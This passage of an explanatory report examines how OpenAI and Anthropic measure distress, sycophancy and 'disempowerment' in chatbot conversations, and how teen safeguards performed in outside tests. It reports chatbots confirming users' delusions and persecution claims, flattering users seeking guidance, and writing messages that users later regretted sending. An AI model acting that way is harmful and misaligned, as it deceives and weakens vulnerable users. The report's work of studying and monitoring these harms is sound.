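where f is the share of all chats flagged, a is the share of harmful chats the classifier catches, and b is the share of harmless chats it wrongly flags. Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%. But the correction is fragile. If b were really 1.1% and the company still believed it was 1%, its estimate would be 0.21%, more than double the truth. If b were really 0.9%, the estimate would fall below zero.

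OpenAI acknowledges this problem. It accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and it warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published its first estimates on 27 October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
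| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a press report that Sharma and colleagues cite. On that basis, about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning, and about 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them were probably unwell already and told the chatbot about it. OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

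OpenAI had already updated the model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation, avoid confirming delusions and direct people towards professional help. In one published example, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do that.

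OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in live use | Fall in poor replies according to clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, but the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the columns are not directly comparable. The clinicians' figures are still more convincing because people outside OpenAI judged the replies, although the company recruited them. The automated scores come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

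The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Agreement of 74% would then be only about 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The estimates of weekly users also depend on how accurately OpenAI identified people at risk, which the clinicians' agreement about replies does not measure.

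*An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rate for suicidal planning still held, it would now apply to about 1.35 million people a week. But OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with its first ones, because its definitions and methods were still changing.

### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

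Sharma and colleagues looked for a less obvious harm, which they call disempowerment. A conversation is disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

| Potential harm | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
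|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | A user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

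The risk depended on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% for software development. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and advised users how many hours to wait before sending them. In another, it answered users' claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

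Some people apparently acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One summary includes the remark "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

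The published margins of error cover only sampling error, which is small. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false positives. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Anthropic says its users "are not being passively manipulated", because they usually ask for this kind of help and accept it. That fairly describes most of the examples, but the company is still responsible. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" is inviting the chatbot to disagree, and agreeing may do harm.

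#### The trend and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, increasing sharply around June 2025.

The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. People discussed risky topics more often, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The trend may therefore be a poor guide to Claude's ordinary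 traffic.

Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with potential for harm. When there were signs that users had acted against their own values, the ratings fell below average. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they did not know the belief was false. A company that trained on these ratings could repeat the mistake behind the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

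Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to select the highest-scoring one. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. Training with this model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix the problem either.

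#### Newer figures on sycophancy

Anthropic later sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, covering about 639,000 users, and picked out those where people wanted personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. These figures are much higher than those for severe disempowerment because they cover only requests for guidance and include milder faults.

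Anthropic used what it learned from monitoring at the design stage, to create new training data. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when it gave relationship guidance, and it improved on other topics too. However, the classifier measured sycophancy by whether Claude pushed back and held its position, so a model could score better by disagreeing more often without giving wiser advice.

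### What happens after a flag

The mildest consequence of a flag is a different reply. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that switches to another model when a conversation becomes sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the system decides message by message and that each switch is temporary. A false flag does little harm here, so a company can set a low threshold for flagging. Even so, Turley was responding to strong reactions from users, some of whom had noticed the change.

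A decision based on one message can miss danger that builds gradually. OpenAI has introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

A flag can also lead to a crisis referral, in which the chatbot gives the user a helpline number or urges them to see a doctor. One unnecessary referral does little harm, but people may stop reading referrals if they see too many.

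Alerting another person is a much more serious step. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to get alerts about possible danger. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact as well. A false alert can frighten a family or expose something a teenager wanted to keep private, and even a correct one can be dangerous if the parent is abusive. If a company sent an alert for every flag in the earlier example, about 92% of them would be false.

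Staff may also read flagged conversations. Anthropic states that its Trust and Safety team may review conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy.

A rollback requires evidence about a whole version of the model, and a count of flags provides little. Suppose an update doubles the number of harmful chats from 1,000 to 2,000 in a million. With the classifier from the first example, flags rise about 8%, from 10,890 to 11,780. A school holiday or a change in the news could easily hide such an increase. If reviewers checked a random sample of the flags, they would find that the share that were correct had risen from 8% to 15%, which is much easier to notice.

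### The tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17 rather than a separate app. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for sensible use of digital media, published its assessment on 7 October. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the group's testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

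#### Missed alerts to parents

The testers created more than a dozen accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. One, a 14-year-old called Amara, asked for a plan to end her life. Another described hiding an eating disorder from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert.

Accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, but only four.

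| Test account | Prompts that warranted crisis help | Alerts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| After the launch | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

The later alerts did not tell parents when the conversation had happened, and OpenAI sent no further alerts as the teenager continued to describe suicide and self-harm. The institute contrasts this with mental health apps made for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

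OpenAI replied that the tests do not reflect how its safeguards work. The company said most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News. Accounts need to be linked for about three hours before parents can receive alerts, and OpenAI added this to its help page only after reviewing the draft assessment. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion.

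The reply weakens part of the evidence. The institute did not publish how many accounts had been linked for long enough, so outsiders can't tell how many alerts were really missed. The institute also suspects that alerts depend on a long history of troubling conversations, but the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks and may also have been linked for longer than the new ones. Testers could tell the two explanations apart by linking new accounts, waiting a day, and then holding one explicit conversation on each.

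The reply addresses only part of the complaint, because some accounts had still produced no alert after the three-hour mark and parents had no way of knowing about the delay. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, so its harsh verdict is harder to dismiss as hostility.

#### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

Child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a crisis referral. The testers sent them from a 13-year-old's account before and after the launch.

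| Content of the reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any helpline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in referrals of any kind amounts to only about six prompts, so it may be due to chance. The fall in referrals to helplines is more worrying. These fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the experts thought did not need any.

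The replies were often good in other respects. ChatGPT refused to help a teenager hide an eating disorder from her mother, recognised fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as dangerous, and told her to see a doctor. But it had almost stopped asking questions such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment. The share of its replies to these prompts that ended with a question fell from 28% before the launch to 2% afterwards.

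A tester posing as a teenager told ChatGPT they were hearing voices after four days without sleep. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to pick which of two replies they preferred, though a person in that state is a poor judge of which reply is safer.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused all of these differences. The institute also did not measure how often its reviewers agreed.

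Many teenagers may never receive the protections. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's age in its replies but had not switched to the teen settings after about 1,000 prompts over seven days. In an earlier article, the Youth AI Safety Institute argued that parental controls do not help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

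### Companies that count their own harms

Both companies decide what counts as harm, choose how to measure it and publish the results themselves, so either could make its product look safer by narrowing a definition. Neither appears to have hidden the problem entirely, since both reported figures that attracted criticism, but outsiders cannot check the counts.

The companies' figures also cannot be compared, because OpenAI counts users per week and Anthropic counts conversations. If each person had ten conversations a week and severe distortion of beliefs occurred at random, Anthropic's rate of 0.076% of conversations would mean that about 0.76% of users were affected each week. If a few people had most of the conversations with severe distortion, the share of users would be much smaller.

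Anthropic has published the criteria and prompts that Sharma and colleagues used, so another company could apply them to its own chats. OpenAI's use of clinicians partly answers the same objection. Neither step lets an independent researcher repeat the count on a random sample of conversations.

Anthropic (2026) let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of its usage data, and each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. It could object to a finding on grounds such as privacy or accuracy, but not because the finding was embarrassing.

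The Stanford group's results are relevant to autonomy. People gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, but in nearly three quarters they set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. However, none of the three groups set out to check Anthropic's estimates of harm, and the company still ran the tool.

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to share data and let outsiders test its products before release. Tests with invented teenagers, like the institute's own, can show that a safeguard fails, but measuring how often it fails requires records of real use.

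### Privacy and the errors it hides

Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the summaries it planned to release, and gave them two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they identified nobody. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require more people in each group.

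The audit is good evidence that the published summaries protect users, but it did not cover how Anthropic handles conversations internally, how well it secures them, or what happens when staff review a flagged chat. The sale of Character.AI's records shows that sensitive data can still exist after the company's reason for collecting it is gone.

Protecting privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. If researchers ask the tool to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic warns that the tool may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer as "overconfidence". Anthropic had to withdraw one set of results from the Oxford study because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading summaries. The outside researchers could first test their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could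 read the originals, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic.

Anthropic therefore advises against using the summaries to measure how common a harm is. Sharma and colleagues' main rates don't have this problem because they come from fixed categories. Their finding that flattery was the most common route to distorted beliefs is less certain because it relies partly on group sizes.

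Summaries of many users' conversations also cannot help a particular person in danger. To help that person, a company has to connect a flag to an account, and an alert to a parent has to identify the teenager. A reasonable compromise is to use anonymous summaries for research, change the reply automatically when a classifier detects possible distress, and reserve human review and alerts for strong evidence of immediate danger. Users should know beforehand which of their conversations another person might see.

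### Harms that build up slowly

Someone might ask a chatbot every evening for a year to write a message to their partner. Each request looks harmless, but by the end the person may struggle to have a difficult conversation without help. A classifier that rates each chat separately would probably miss this. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

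Problems can also build up within one long conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025), carried out with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often handled short, clear prompts about mental health well, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations like those real teenagers have. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both findings may be true, since Common Sense Media tested a wider range of conditions.

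To detect slower harms, a company would have to link a person's conversations over months, which would create the kind of detailed record that privacy protections are meant to prevent. Anthropic's privacy assessment assumes that each study uses a fresh random sample, and the company would have to reconsider it before following people over time. The best alternative is probably to recruit volunteers, survey them regularly about their friendships, decisions and well-being, and compare their answers with chats they have agreed to share. Volunteers may differ from other users, but they can report what happened after they closed the app.
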